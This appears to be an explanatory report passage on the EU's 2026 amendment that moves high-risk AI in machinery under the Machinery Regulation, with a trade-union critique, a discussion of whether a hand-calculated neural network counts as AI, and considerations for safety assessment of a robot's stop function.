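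In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk AI in machinery had been due to come directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but the amendment removes most of the Act's direct application to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for these requirements exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the standards developed for the AI Act.

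In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation criticise the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that the new requirements will be weaker than those in the AI Act and that workers will go without specific protection until 2028.

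Their concern about the content is reasonable, because nobody can yet read the new requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that the amendment's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Their concern about the delay is a weaker objection to the move itself, because the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Leaving machinery under the AI Act would have brought protection sooner only if lawmakers had also kept the earlier date.

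The new requirements could matter for calculated networks even if they are not self-evolving. The amended AI Act has a provision for high-risk systems developed without training, and its categories for assessors include rule-based "symbolic AI". But according to a recital in the original Act, its definition of AI should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. The three-state network fits that exclusion well. The case for exclusion is weaker if a synthesis tool computed the table from a formula, because people wrote the requirements but a program worked out the rules.

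The regulation may change again. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) concerns a separate proposal on digitalisation and common specifications, which lawmakers had not adopted as of late June 2026.

### Why an assessor might prefer a conventional controller

Even if the law treats a calculated network like other fixed logic, an assessor may ask why the manufacturer didn't use a conventional safety controller, since ordinary code can run the same table. Suppliers sell such controllers with failure-rate data and built-in fault detection, and assessors know how to examine them. If the network runs as software on one of these controllers, the hardware evidence still applies, but the assessor has to check 45 weights as well as the table.

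On a neuromorphic chip, the manufacturer would have to produce the hardware evidence as well. The network's small size would help, because the robot could test all 24 combinations of state and input at every start, with the motor disconnected. At ten cycles a second, this would take 2.4 seconds. The test would detect a permanently broken neuron before anyone was at risk. To detect a neuron that breaks after the test, the robot would need a second channel or a monitor that works while it is driving.

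There is also little precedent. None of the hand-designed networks in the robot experiments had a safety-critical task, so those experiments don't show how an assessor would judge a network that did. A manufacturer who wants a neuromorphic chip for its low power use could put the Stop function on a small conventional controller that cuts power to the motors, and use the chip for everything else. The calculated network would then not need to meet performance level d, but its proof would no longer be the main evidence that the robot stops for people.
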